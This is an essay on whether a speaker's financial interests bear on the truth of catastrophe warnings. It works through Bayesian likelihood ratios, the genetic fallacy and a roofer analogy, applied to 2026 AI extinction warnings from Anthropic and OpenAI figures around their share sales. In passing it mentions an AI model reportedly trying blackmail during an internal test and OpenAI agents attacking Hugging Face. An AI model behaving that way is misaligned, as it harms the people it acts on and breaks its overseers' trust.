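# Whether a speaker's interests bear on the truth of a catastrophe warning

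## The dispute and the terms it needs

People who warn of a catastrophe often stand to gain or lose if others believe them, and hearers have long disagreed about how to weigh that. In the autumn of 2026 this became a public quarrel about artificial intelligence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI echoed him. Both companies had meanwhile moved towards selling shares to the public. OpenAI had filed confidentially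 in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), but by November it did not plan to list before the following year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Anthropic began trading on 19 November at a valuation that WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) put at around $1.5 trillion. Critics called the warnings marketing. Richard Seymour made this charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, described extinction by AI as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

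Twentieth-century tobacco companies are the opposite case. They publicly denied that anyone had shown cigarettes to cause disease, while their own research, which the public could not see, pointed to the danger.

### Three questions

People arguing about AI conflate three questions: whether the danger is real, whether the speaker is sincere, and how much weight a listener should give the speaker's word.

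Much of what Coxon and his colleagues wrote concerns sincerity. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and added that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately". TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. A hearer could accept all of this and still think extinction very unlikely, because these are statements about what people at the companies believe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) took roughly this position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepted that Coxon, after about three years at the two companies, could testify to what people there think, but he rejected the forecast of extinction within five years.

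Critics of the warnings also conflate the questions. According to its own summary, Seymour's article in Jacobin treats extinction by AI both as a sales pitch and as a "fantasy". The first claim is about why people talk of extinction and the second is about whether it could happen, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

Politico commissioned a survey of 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September that asked separately whether AI executives believe their own warnings and how great the danger is. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish newspaper report, gives the figures. About half of the respondents thought the executives sincerely believe their warnings, while 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy. On the danger itself, 17% thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20% thought the risk seriously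 high and a third thought it moderate. About 70% therefore saw at least a moderate risk, so roughly a fifth of the sample, at least, saw such a risk without saying the executives were sincere, either because they thought the warnings were marketing or because they had no view.

A case with less at stake shows why the answers can differ. A roofer tells a householder that his roof will collapse this winter unless he replaces it, and offers to do the work for $20,000. Perhaps the beams are rotten and she knows it. Perhaps she never looked at the beams and made the story up to get the job, but they happen to be rotten. Or she may have looked and believe what she says, but have mistaken an old water stain for rot.

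How far the householder should believe her is another separate question. If he learns that she has said the same thing at every house in the street, her saying it at his door gives him no evidence about his own roof, even if his roof is the rotten one and even if she is honestly afraid for him.

### Assertion, argument, interest

So far the roofer has only asserted something. If the householder believes her because she said it, he is relying on testimony, meaning a speaker's assertion taken as evidence, apart from any argument for it. Now suppose she invites him up the ladder and pushes a screwdriver two inches into a beam. She has given him an argument: sound timber resists a screwdriver, this timber does not, and beams in that state cannot carry a winter's snow. He can test the second step himself and ask any builder about the other two, so he doesn't need to know what she charges.

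Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is an assertion in this sense. Anthony Ha, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, objected that the number looks like a subjective probability with no verifiable calculation behind it, according to a Chinese account of the discussion, 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). An argument for the same conclusion would have to start from something a hearer can examine, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It would also have to give reasons to expect more capable systems to do more harm.

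In practice speakers mix the two. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei answered the charge of "safety theater" by saying that outsiders can verify some of his claims now, while others depend on the future. An argument may also contain an assertion. If a company reasons from its report that its model tried to blackmail someone during an internal test, anyone may be able to check the reasoning, but the hearer still takes the company's word for the test.

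An interest is what a speaker stands to gain or lose by being believed, whether or not the speaker is sincere. It belongs to the speaker's situation, and an observer can often establish it without guessing at anyone's state of mind. Anthropic's seven founders, for instance, sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, at $83 each, as WGCU reported. That comes to about $1.9 billion. They therefore had a large interest in what investors thought of the company, whatever they privately expect from AI. (Whether talk of extinction makes investors pay more or less is a separate dispute, and a live one.)

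Pointing out a speaker's interest is therefore not the same as accusing them of lying, though the people criticised usually hear it that way. Several of the critics are careful about this. Kirsten Korosec, another TechCrunch editor in the discussion that 凤凰网 summarised, thought that many researchers and executives are probably sincerely worried, and that their warnings also happen to advertise how capable the models are. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, wrote in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings are part of the sales effort, "intentional or not", and that the risks can also be real. Both offer a motive critique, an argument that a claim deserves less belief because of the speaker's interests, and neither critique assumes that the speaker is lying.

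Interests can bias a warning even when the speaker is sincere. A roofer who has spent twenty years tearing out rotten beams earns her living from finding rot, vividly remembers the collapses, and rarely checks on the roofs she left alone. She may come to see rot where there is none, and her honesty won't correct the bias because she doesn't know she has it. Something similar could be true of people who joined an AI company because they already expected AI to transform the world, and who have worked among colleagues who expect the same. The bias could also run the other way, since an engineer whose savings are in company shares has a reason to underestimate the danger.

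An honest speaker can be wrong through ignorance as well as bias. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports the objection that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they imagine the catastrophe will come. If that is right, their sincerity gives little reason to believe them on those points, whether or not they are paid for their work.

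### Putting numbers on a speaker's word

The third question, how much a speaker's word should move a hearer, has a standard treatment in probability theory. It starts from the prior, which is the probability a hearer gives a claim before hearing the warning. It then asks for the likelihood ratio: how probable the warning is if the danger is real, divided by how probable it is if the danger is not real. Bayes' rule combines them. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9 (one chance for, nine against):

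posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds the hearer should give the claim once the warning has come.

Suppose that in the householder's town one roof in ten of that age is close to collapse, so his prior odds are 1 to 9, and that the roofer warns 90% of the people whose roofs are failing and 30% of the people whose roofs are sound. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. Counting houses gives the same answer. Out of 100 such houses, 10 have failing roofs, and 9 of their owners hear the warning. The other 90 have sound roofs, and 27 of their owners hear it. Of the 36 people she warns, 9 are in danger, or one in four.

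The calculation takes account of how often the roofer warns the owners of sound roofs, not whether she is sincere. She may warn 30% of them because she is a cheat who invents rot or because she honestly mistakes stains for rot, and the householder should end at 25% in either case. Her honesty and her interest in the job matter to him only so far as they change how often she raises false alarms. If she warned everybody, the ratio would be 1 and he would stay at his original 10%.

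His starting probability also matters. A neighbour has a newer house, and only one in a hundred such houses has a failing roof. After hearing the same roofer and applying the same ratio of 3, the neighbour ends at about 3%. The two trust the roofer equally but reach very different probabilities. Some of the disagreement about AI may have the same cause. People who trust Amodei equally can still disagree about extinction because they gave it very different probabilities before he spoke.

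The ratio is harder to apply to Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* noted that its rival SpaceX had used only 38. But American companies have to disclose risks when they sell shares, and Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who studies such offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. A company would probably include one whether or not its product threatened anyone, so the length by itself is very weak evidence of danger. The filing's statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is much less routine. To weigh it, a reader would have to judge how likely Anthropic's lawyers and executives were to include such a sentence if the danger were not real. There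 is no set of comparable companies from which to count how often that happens, so for AI the numbers in Bayes' rule are matters of judgement, and people can dispute every one of them.

### The two positions

Those who defend the warnings hold that motives do not settle truth. Whether advanced AI kills people depends on how the systems work and what people do with them, not on who profits from the warnings. Concluding that a claim is false solely because of who holds it is an error that logicians call the genetic fallacy. Defenders add that asking who gains gives people an excuse not to examine the danger, and that doing so routinely would mean dismissing the best-informed witnesses, since the people who know most about a technology usually make their living from it. Many defenders also deny that the alleged motives exist. Scott Alexander considers and rejects each of them in Astral Codex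 Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false" because the concern is decades older than the companies, though he granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate. His testimony is published on openparliament.ca.

The other side answers that a reasonable hearer gives less weight to testimony from an interested speaker. Hardly anyone outside the companies can examine an unreleased model, so on many points the public has little more than the companies' word. Their word is evidence only to the extent that they would have said something different if there were no danger, and a business that needs enormous sums from investors always has a reason to describe its product as immensely powerful. This side therefore recommends discounting, which in terms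 of Bayes' rule means moving the likelihood ratio towards 1 because the speaker might have said the same thing anyway. Discounting the warning does not require believing that AI is safe. Talking Points Memo calls scepticism about the claims of AI developers "very reasonable" and in the same passage warns left-leaning critics against dismissing the danger by reflex. Before they become as frightened as Coxon, people on this side want a reason that would still be a reason if somebody else had given it.

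## Why a motive cannot make a warning false

The defenders' reply starts from a point that is hard to dispute: a speaker's motive does not affect whether her statement is true. If a roofer who hopes to earn $20,000 tells a householder that his beams are rotten, whether she is right depends only on the condition of the beams. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a belief that a cat is on the mat. If the cat is there, the belief is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether he got it by looking at the mat or from a blow to the head.

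Arguments work the same way. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Neither property depends on who makes the argument. When the roofer pushes a screwdriver into a beam and reasons from what happens, a neighbour with nothing to sell could repeat her reasoning word for word, and it would be just as good. Suppose an AI company that is about to sell shares argues from the July attack on Hugging Face that more capable systems will do more harm. To show that the argument is unsound, a critic has to find a false premise or a step that does not follow, and the share sale is neither.

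So there is no direct route from "the speaker profits" to "the claim is false". Someone who takes it commits the genetic fallacy.

### The fallacy and the personal attack

Writers on logic commonly credit the name "genetic fallacy" to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, whose textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* came out in 1934, though Klement says only that it "probably" dates from the 1920s or 1930s. It first meant confusing a scientific theory's history with its logical structure. In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew the distinction that later writers use to explain the mistake. As *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) recounts, he separated the context of discovery, which is how someone came to have an idea, from the context of justification, which is how well the evidence supports it. If a physicist thinks of a theorem in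 a dream and proves it the next morning, other physicists will check the proof, even if psychologists study the dream.

Textbooks have since defined the fallacy in several conflicting ways. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, holds that reasoning from origins is an error only when it relies on irrelevant facts about the origin. He adds that the relevance of a given fact is often exactly what people disagree about.

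When someone rejects a claim because of the speaker's interests, the genetic fallacy overlaps with the ad hominem argument, which answers a claim by attacking the person who made it. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* summarises how textbooks usually describe one version, the circumstantial ad hominem, which alleges that a self-interested motive or a dogmatic bias lies behind an opponent's position. On this account, the argument is a fallacy because motives and biases are irrelevant to the position's merits.

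Douglas Walton, a Canadian logician, thought this too crude. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) prefer to keep the word "circumstantial" for the charge that a speaker's conduct is inconsistent with his words, and they call the charge that his words serve his interests the bias type. For example, a critic charges an AI executive with inconsistency by saying that he would stop building these systems if he believed his own warning, and with bias by saying that the warning helps to sell shares.

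Krabbe and Walton illustrate bias with Wilma, who argues that reports of acid rain exaggerate the problem. Bob points out that she sits on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob has contributed something useful, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about the connection, but he has not refuted her. She now has to answer his objection, and might do so by citing an independent agency that investigated and reached the same conclusion.

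Bob is wrong if he thinks his remark settles the question. Had Wilma said that acid rain was a serious problem, he could have attacked her for working for a company that causes it. Because he could raise a personal objection to either answer, being able to raise one does not show which answer is right. AI executives are in much the same position, since they seem to be protecting a product when they play down the danger, and either advertising one or being hypocritical when they play it up.

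Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions to ask about any ad hominem attack, including whether the attacker concludes only that the speaker's credibility is open to doubt, or that the speaker's conclusion is false. His example is a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child may have a good point if he merely doubts her sincerity, though she may reasonably answer that nicotine is addictive and that she has tried to stop. If he dismisses her argument that smoking is unhealthy, he commits the fallacy, because a picture of a diseased lung is as good evidence from a smoker as from anyone else. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, similarly finds no logical mistake in raising a doubt about an opponent's good faith, provided the doubt is provisional.

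Much of the criticism of AI warnings is of the milder kind, and it is often aimed at bare assertions, such as Evan Hubinger's figure for the chance of extinction. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that doubting a claim made on someone's say-so is a response to a statement, not to an argument. A critic can hardly be accused of avoiding an argument that nobody has offered.

### When an origin does bear on truth

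If origins were never relevant, nobody could learn anything from a thermometer or a witness. Klement sets out eight forms of argument that reason from the way a belief arose without committing a fallacy. Five of them apply when the hearer already knows something about that origin:

1. The fact itself helped to cause the belief. The roofer believes that the beam is rotten because the rot let her screwdriver in, so the beam is rotten. This is valid but close to circular, since nobody could know the premise without already knowing about the rot.
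2. The belief came from a highly reliable process, meaning one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. Klement's example is a person with good eyesight looking at a medium-sized object a few feet away in daylight. What that person believes about the object is probably true.
3. A fact that makes the belief false helped to cause it. Klement imagines mirrors around the mat that make a cat underneath it look as if it were on top.
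4. The belief came from a highly anti-reliable process, which produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, so the belief is probably false.
5. Some other fact caused the belief and also makes it likely to be true. The roofer has watched water run down the inside wall in every storm for years, and walls like that usually have rotten beams above them.

Forms 3 and 4 show that a belief's origin can in principle count against it. Klement thinks people can rarely use these forms, because few processes lead anyone systematically into error. His examples are a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything his parents believe, and a person who trusts an astrologer's very detailed predictions.

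Much more often, a critic discovers that a belief came from a process unconnected to whether it is true. Klement compares such a process to a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is therefore right about half the time. He treats wishful thinking as unreliable in the same sense. If the householder learns that the roofer never climbed the ladder and gives the same warning at every door, form 2 no longer gives him a reason to believe her. But form 4 does not give him a reason to think that his roof is sound, because greed did not lead her to pick out the sound roofs.

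Klement's definition of anti-reliability needs some care where the danger is rare. If an eight-ball decided which owners to warn among the previous section's hundred houses, ten of which have failing roofs, it would warn about half of each group, or 5 owners of failing roofs and 45 owners of sound ones. Nine in ten of its warnings would be false, so by a simple count it would look strongly anti-reliable. Yet an owner it warned would still have a one in ten chance of a failing roof, the same as before the warning. Its warnings would be mostly false only because most roofs are sound. The roofer also gave more false warnings than true ones at those houses, yet her warnings were a reason for more concern.

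A critic who shows that most predictions of disaster turn out false has given a good reason to start from a low probability, but he has not shown that the next prediction should lower that probability further. It should do so only if the speaker warns more often when there is no danger than when there is. A roofer might do this if replacing tiles over good beams was quick and profitable, and she avoided the houses where the job would be difficult. A similar argument about AI would be that companies with lethal products hide the danger, as tobacco companies did, so a company that announces the danger probably has a harmless product. This argument has the right form, but it needs evidence about how often makers of dangerous products and makers of harmless ones give such warnings. A profit motive alone does not supply that evidence, because a company that gains from frightening people gains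 whether or not they are in danger.

### A warning explained by profit

Hearers seldom know what caused a belief, so they usually guess. Klement's sixth and seventh forms of argument use that guess as a premise. The best explanation of why someone holds a belief is that the fact caused it, or that she reached it by a reliable process, so the belief is true or probably true. He calls this self-referential abduction, where abduction means reasoning to the best explanation. His ambitious examples include the argument that physical objects must exist because their existence best explains why almost everyone believes in them.

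Many people reason that those who work on AI systems know them best, and that many of those workers are frightened, which would be odd if there were nothing to fear. Readers may draw the same inference from Samuel Marks's remark that concern at Anthropic generally rises with seniority.

A critic can attack an argument of this kind by pointing to the causes of the belief, which the textbooks call irrelevant. In Klement's eighth form, the critic replies that something else explains the belief better than the proposed explanation does, and that the argument from the belief to its truth is therefore unsound. Klement allows the rival explanation to mention the believer's culture, class or wishes, as standard examples of the genetic fallacy do. Such a reply is legitimate here because the defender was the first to bring in the causes of the belief.

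A hearer who takes a warning as evidence makes two inferences, first from what the speaker says to what the speaker believes, and then from that belief to what is true. A profit motive can be a rival explanation for either the statement or the belief. Klement's forms begin with beliefs, so they cover only the second inference. If executives talk about extinction because it impresses investors, and do not believe what they say, the first inference fails. If they do believe it, but only because people in their position find it pleasant to think that they are building the most powerful technology in history, the second fails. Jacob Coxon's report that executives express fear in private gives some support to the first inference but none to the second.

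A critic who points to a motive must show that it explains the warning better than the rival explanation does. Klement gives the example of a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store. An onlooker infers that he will buy something, but would drop that inference if the man were also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol. Learning that he is short of money would weaken it much less, since people who are short of money buy things too. Most speakers gain something by being believed, so a motive alone is similarly weak evidence. A stronger critique would show, for instance, that a company warned of catastrophe only in the weeks when it was raising money.

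If David Krueger is right that the concern about AI is decades older than the AI companies, their profits cannot explain why anyone first held it, though profits might still explain why executives repeat it. The concern's age does not show that it is correct, since people can be wrong about something for decades.

Suppose the critic shows that profit explains the warnings better than danger does. He has then undercut the warnings, meaning that he has removed the support they seemed to give to the claim of danger. To refute that claim, he would need evidence that the danger is not real. If a prosecution witness turns out to have taken a bribe, the jury should disregard her testimony, but the bribe does not show that the defendant is innocent. Someone who hears an undercut warning should likewise return to the probability that the rest of the evidence supports, which might be high or low.

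People easily miss the difference between a speaker's motive and the truth of a warning. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A reader who hears that warnings of extinction are a sales pitch may come away feeling that AI is safe, without having heard any evidence that it is.

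How much a warning has to lose depends on what supported it in the first place. Queloz discusses practices that draw their authority from their own history. The Catholic clergy, for example, trace theirs through an unbroken line of popes and bishops to the Apostles, and a historian who found a gap in that line would damage the claim. An insider's bare warning is exposed in a similar way, because its main support is the story of how the insider came to know. An argument is much less exposed. Klement imagines a mathematician who has finished a long proof of a surprising theorem and reassures himself that he seldom makes mistakes. If someone reminds him that he was under pressure to publish, the reassurance weakens, but the proof on his desk is exactly as good as it was, and he can read it again. (Whether his motives should still matter to a reader who has checked every line is a further question.)

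### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Whether a speaker profits from a claim or makes a sacrifice for it does not determine whether the claim is true. Klement describes a politician who takes a position on gun control because a study showed that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. It would be a fallacy to infer from this that her position is wrong. He then supposes that the position loses her campaign money. Voters might admire her courage, but they would be equally mistaken to infer that she must be right.

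Some textbooks define the genetic fallacy so that it covers only arguments that attack an idea by condemning its source. Klement notices that this definition does not fit the textbooks' own explanation of the fallacy. Morris Engel's textbook says that how an idea originated is "irrelevant to its viability". If that were true, praising an idea's source would prove as little as condemning it.

A speaker's sacrifice does not guarantee that a warning is true, though defenders of AI warnings are sometimes tempted to argue as if it did. Coxon left Anthropic shortly before its shares began trading, which counts against one rival explanation, that he was promoting his employer's product. It does not count against the others. He may have misjudged the evidence or spent too long among people who agreed with him, and people have given up much more than a job for false beliefs. Still, a warning that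 goes against the speaker's interest can be better evidence than one that serves it.

### Boudry's objection

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, thinks logicians should give up the idea of a genetic fallacy. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he argues that the origin of a belief is irrelevant only for someone who has strong independent evidence for it. Someone with a proof that there is no largest prime number need not care that he learned this while drunk or from a Nazi teacher, or that he once bet money on it. But most beliefs do not come with a proof. If a man claims that the CIA is tapping his phone, and his friend then learns that he suffers from persecutory delusions, the friend will stop taking the claim seriously. Boudry thinks the friend is right to do so, even though the CIA could still be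 listening.

Boudry begins with a case in which the origin of a claim is irrelevant. By his account, Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and its scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. Hitler, who loathed smoking, gave his own money to an institute that studied its dangers. When Western countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry asked whether they wanted to follow the Nazis. Boudry replies that overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and that people would have found this out even if the Nazi party had never existed.

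That evidence took time to arrive, however. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* dates the first articles with solid evidence of the risks to 1950. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising and health education in West Germany, treats the risks as generally established internationally only with reports by London's Royal College of Physicians in 1962 and the US Surgeon General in 1964. Suppose a doctor in 1942 knew of the danger only from German research. Hitler hated smoking and helped to pay for the work, so the researchers had a motive to find harm, and on Boudry's principle the doctor could fairly withhold judgment until someone else had studied the question. By 1964 he no longer had that excuse. Cigarettes caused cancer in both years, but what a doctor could reasonably believe about them had changed. If he had concluded in 1942 that cigarettes must be harmless because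 Hitler disliked them, he would have been wrong, and his patients might have died as a result.

The example therefore supports both Boudry and the logicians, because they are answering different questions. The logicians ask whether a claim's origin can settle whether it is true, while Boudry asks whether its origin should affect how far a person believes it when there is little else to go on. He concedes that debunking arguments like these are never deductively valid and that it would be fallacious to say they were. He also writes that origins are irrelevant to truth *provided* that one has independent evidence. A commenter below his article replies that they are irrelevant to truth in any case, since a proof exposes the truth and does not alter it.

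Boudry's most persuasive examples also rely on claims that were improbable to begin with. The CIA has no interest in most people's phones. Once delusion explains the man's suspicion, his friend is left with the very small chance that the CIA is listening, which feels like a refutation. If the man were a foreign arms dealer with the same diagnosis, the friend would be unwise to laugh, because the CIA might well be listening to him anyway. Similarly, someone who already thought extinction by AI far-fetched will think the companies' profits settle the question, while someone who thought it likely for other reasons will think only that they have lost one source of evidence.

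The householder still has to decide about his roof. Suppose he has no ladder, winter is three weeks away, and the only person who has looked at the beams wants $20,000 to replace them. Neither her interest in the money nor her apparent honesty settles whether the beams are rotten. He needs to know how much more worried her warning should make him, and the logic of the genetic fallacy can't help him work that out.

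## How far an interested warning should change a hearer's mind

Suppose the householder instead asks a surveyor who has nothing to sell and charges the same fee whatever she reports. She warns the owners of 80% of failing roofs and, because she sometimes mistakes a stain for rot, the owners of 10% of sound ones. Her likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If she warns him, his probability that the roof is failing rises from the same 10% as before to 47% (odds of 8 to 9). Among 100 such houses, she would warn 8 owners who are in danger and 9 who are not.

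### What a motive takes away

Another roofer has the surveyor's skill, but she earns $20,000 if he believes her. Let m be the chance that she warns him whatever state the beams are in. The rest of the time she reports what she finds, as the surveyor would. Then:

probability of a warning if the roof is failing = m + (1 − m) × 0.8

probability of a warning if the roof is sound = m + (1 − m) × 0.1

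If m is 0.5, these are 0.9 and 0.55. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.64, so the householder ends at 15% instead of 47%. If m is 1, she warns everybody, so he stays at 10%.

| Chance that she warns regardless (m) | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

A hearer's first doubts about a speaker's motives lower her confidence in the warning the most. A one-in-ten chance that the roofer would have warned her anyway lowers it by about 15 percentage points, because it nearly doubles the rate of false warnings, from 10% to 19%, while the rate of true ones barely rises, from 80% to 82%. Raising that chance, m, from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers her confidence by less than 5 points more. Further proof of greed should therefore have little effect on a hearer who already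 half distrusts the speaker.

The number m covers sincere bias as well as lying. It also depends on how much the householder knows about his roofer. If half the roofers in town warn everyone and he can't tell whether his is one of them, his m is 0.5.

Skill can only partly make up for a motive. Even if the roofer never made an honest mistake, her ratio could not exceed 1/m, so at m = 0.5 her warning could take him no higher than 18%. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, describe the same ceiling for any source that a hearer only partly trusts. Their formula, like the one above, averages over whether the source is reliable and produces a likelihood ratio. A hearer who uses that ratio has already discounted the warning and doesn't need to do so again. The paper assumes that an unreliable source is as likely to say one thing as the other, so if a hearer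 starts at 50% and gives the source a 60% chance of being reliable, no message from it, however strong, can take him above 80%.

The householder has to estimate m himself. Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, model a listener who has to judge a source's expertise and intentions while also trying to find out what is true. The model predicts that the listener can do this only if he and the source share some knowledge. The householder might, for example, ask the roofer about a neighbour's roof that he knows is sound. If she says it is about to fall in, he should raise his estimate of m.

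### Laplace's bet and Hume's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace made a calculation of this kind in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Someone draws one number from an urn containing a thousand, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. If a lying witness is equally likely to name any of the 999 wrong numbers, he will rarely name 79 falsely, and the probability that 79 was drawn is 90%. Laplace then supposes that the witness has staked money on 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine. The probability drops to 7.5%.

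Laplace notes that the stake also makes the witness more likely to announce 79 if it was drawn. But the witness was already 90% likely to do that, and the chance cannot rise above 100%, so the final probability that 79 was drawn cannot exceed 10 in 121, about 8%. The roofer's warning loses its force for the same reason. Her motive makes both true and false warnings more common, but it increases false ones by a larger proportion because they were rare and true ones were already common.

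In the chapter on miracles of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume named interest as a ground for suspecting witnesses. His better-known rule is that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous still. For roofs, applying the rule means comparing the number of false warnings with the number of true ones. The surveyor's warning narrowly fails, with 9 false to 8 true, and the roofer's at m = 0.5 fails badly, with 99 false to 18 true among 200 houses. After either warning, the householder should still think that his roof is probably sound. But he should not ignore the surveyor, since hardly anyone would sleep under a roof with a 47% chance of collapse.

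### When to end below the starting point

The roofer's motive alone cannot take the householder's estimate of the chance of rot below 10%. He may go lower if her case is weaker than he would expect from someone with her interest. Suppose she has a phone and knows that a photograph of rot would win her the job. She would come down with a convincing photograph 80% of the time if the beams were rotten, and with a misleading one 10% of the time if they were sound. She comes down without one and says only that roofs of this age are often bad. Her remark leaves his estimate at 10%, but the missing photograph has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, which lowers the estimate to about 2%.

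Hahn, Harris and Corner studied a similar effect, which they call "damned by faint praise". In their example, a reference letter says only that James is punctual and polite. A reader who assumes that the referee would have mentioned any ability James had will think less of him. The effect depends on who is writing, since a referee who knew James only slightly might have had nothing more to report. The roofer's interest matters here because it makes her likely to look for proof. A passing neighbour who remarked that the roof looked bad would probably not have taken a photograph, whether or not it was. The inference from missing proof also fails if something prevented the roofer from producing it. A company that keeps its evidence secret for commercial or security reasons may have a stronger case than it shows.

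The householder may also have to go below 10%, depending on where he got that figure. He can probably keep it if he took it from the town's records of collapses, but if it came from a leaflet from the local roofers' association, the association's interest is a reason to lower it. The same applies to someone who gives extinction by AI a probability of 10% because people at AI companies have talked about it for years. Discounting their latest warning takes him back to 10%, and discounting the earlier ones should take him lower.

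Finally, he should go below his prior if he has evidence that the speaker is anti-reliable.

### A speaker who would rather keep quiet

Interests can also discourage warnings. Suppose the seller of the house hires the surveyor, and half of the surveyors in this position stay silent whatever they find, because bad news would lose them the next job. The other half report honestly. Surveyors now give warnings about 40% of failing roofs and 5% of sound ones. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.05, which is still 8. The silent surveyors have removed half of the true warnings and half of the false ones, so a buyer who hears a warning should believe it exactly as much as before.

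Silence, however, loses most of its value as evidence. When an independent surveyor said nothing, the ratio was 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, and a hearer could lower his estimate of the risk from 10% to about 2%. When a surveyor who depends on the seller says nothing, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.95, or 0.63, and the hearer can lower his estimate only to between 6% and 7%. An interest in keeping quiet is therefore a reason to give reassurance less weight, but it does not weaken a warning.

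In this example, a warning against the surveyor's own interest deserves no more belief than a disinterested one, though people often say that such warnings deserve extra belief. A surveyor who loses by warning is not doing it for money, so m falls to zero and the ratio returns to 8. The ratio would rise above 8 only if the prospect of loss also deterred a larger share of honestly mistaken warnings than of true ones.

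A warning may deserve more belief when it goes against the speaker's interests, because a surveyor who expects to lose work over it may check again and keep quiet about anything doubtful. Suppose 10% of roofs are failing, and a surveyor with nothing at stake warns 80% of owners of failing roofs and 10% of owners of sound ones. The ratio of these rates is 8, and an owner who hears her warning should put the chance that his roof is failing at 47%. If the prospect of losing work deters half of the true warnings and 80% of the false ones, the rates fall to 40% and 2%, the ratio rises to 20, and the owner's estimate rises to 69%. But the surveyors who understand beams best may also have the most regular clients to lose. If the prospect of losing work therefore deters three-quarters of the true warnings and only half of the false ones, the ratio falls to 4 and the owner's estimate is 31%, lower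 than if a surveyor with nothing at stake had warned him.

A speaker's sacrifice is informative if the people who make such sacrifices have stronger evidence than those who don't. If they differ instead in how strongly they feel, or how easily they can find another job, the sacrifice may show only that they mean what they say. When an AI researcher resigns in order to speak, a hearer would want to know who else had seen the same evidence and stayed.

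### Five warners and one motive

Several interested warnings might add up even if each is weak evidence. Suppose five roofers inspect the beams, each with an m of 0.5, and all five warn the householder. If their motives are independent, so that one roofer's warning regardless has no bearing on whether the others do the same, he can multiply their ratios. Five factors of 1.64 multiply to about 11.7, which raises his estimate from 10% to 57%.

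Now suppose that all five work for the same firm. There is a 50% chance that the firm has told its staff to recommend a new roof at every house, and otherwise they report what they find. If the roof is failing, the probability of five warnings is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 0.664

and if it is sound, the probability is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.500005

The ratio is only 1.33, and the householder ends up putting the chance of a failing roof at 13%. Five warnings with one shared motive leave him slightly less worried than a single warning did, because five honest inspectors would seldom all agree. Even if the roof were failing, at least one of them would miss the rot about two times in three. Inspectors following the firm's instruction always agree, so their unanimity is mostly evidence that the firm gave one.

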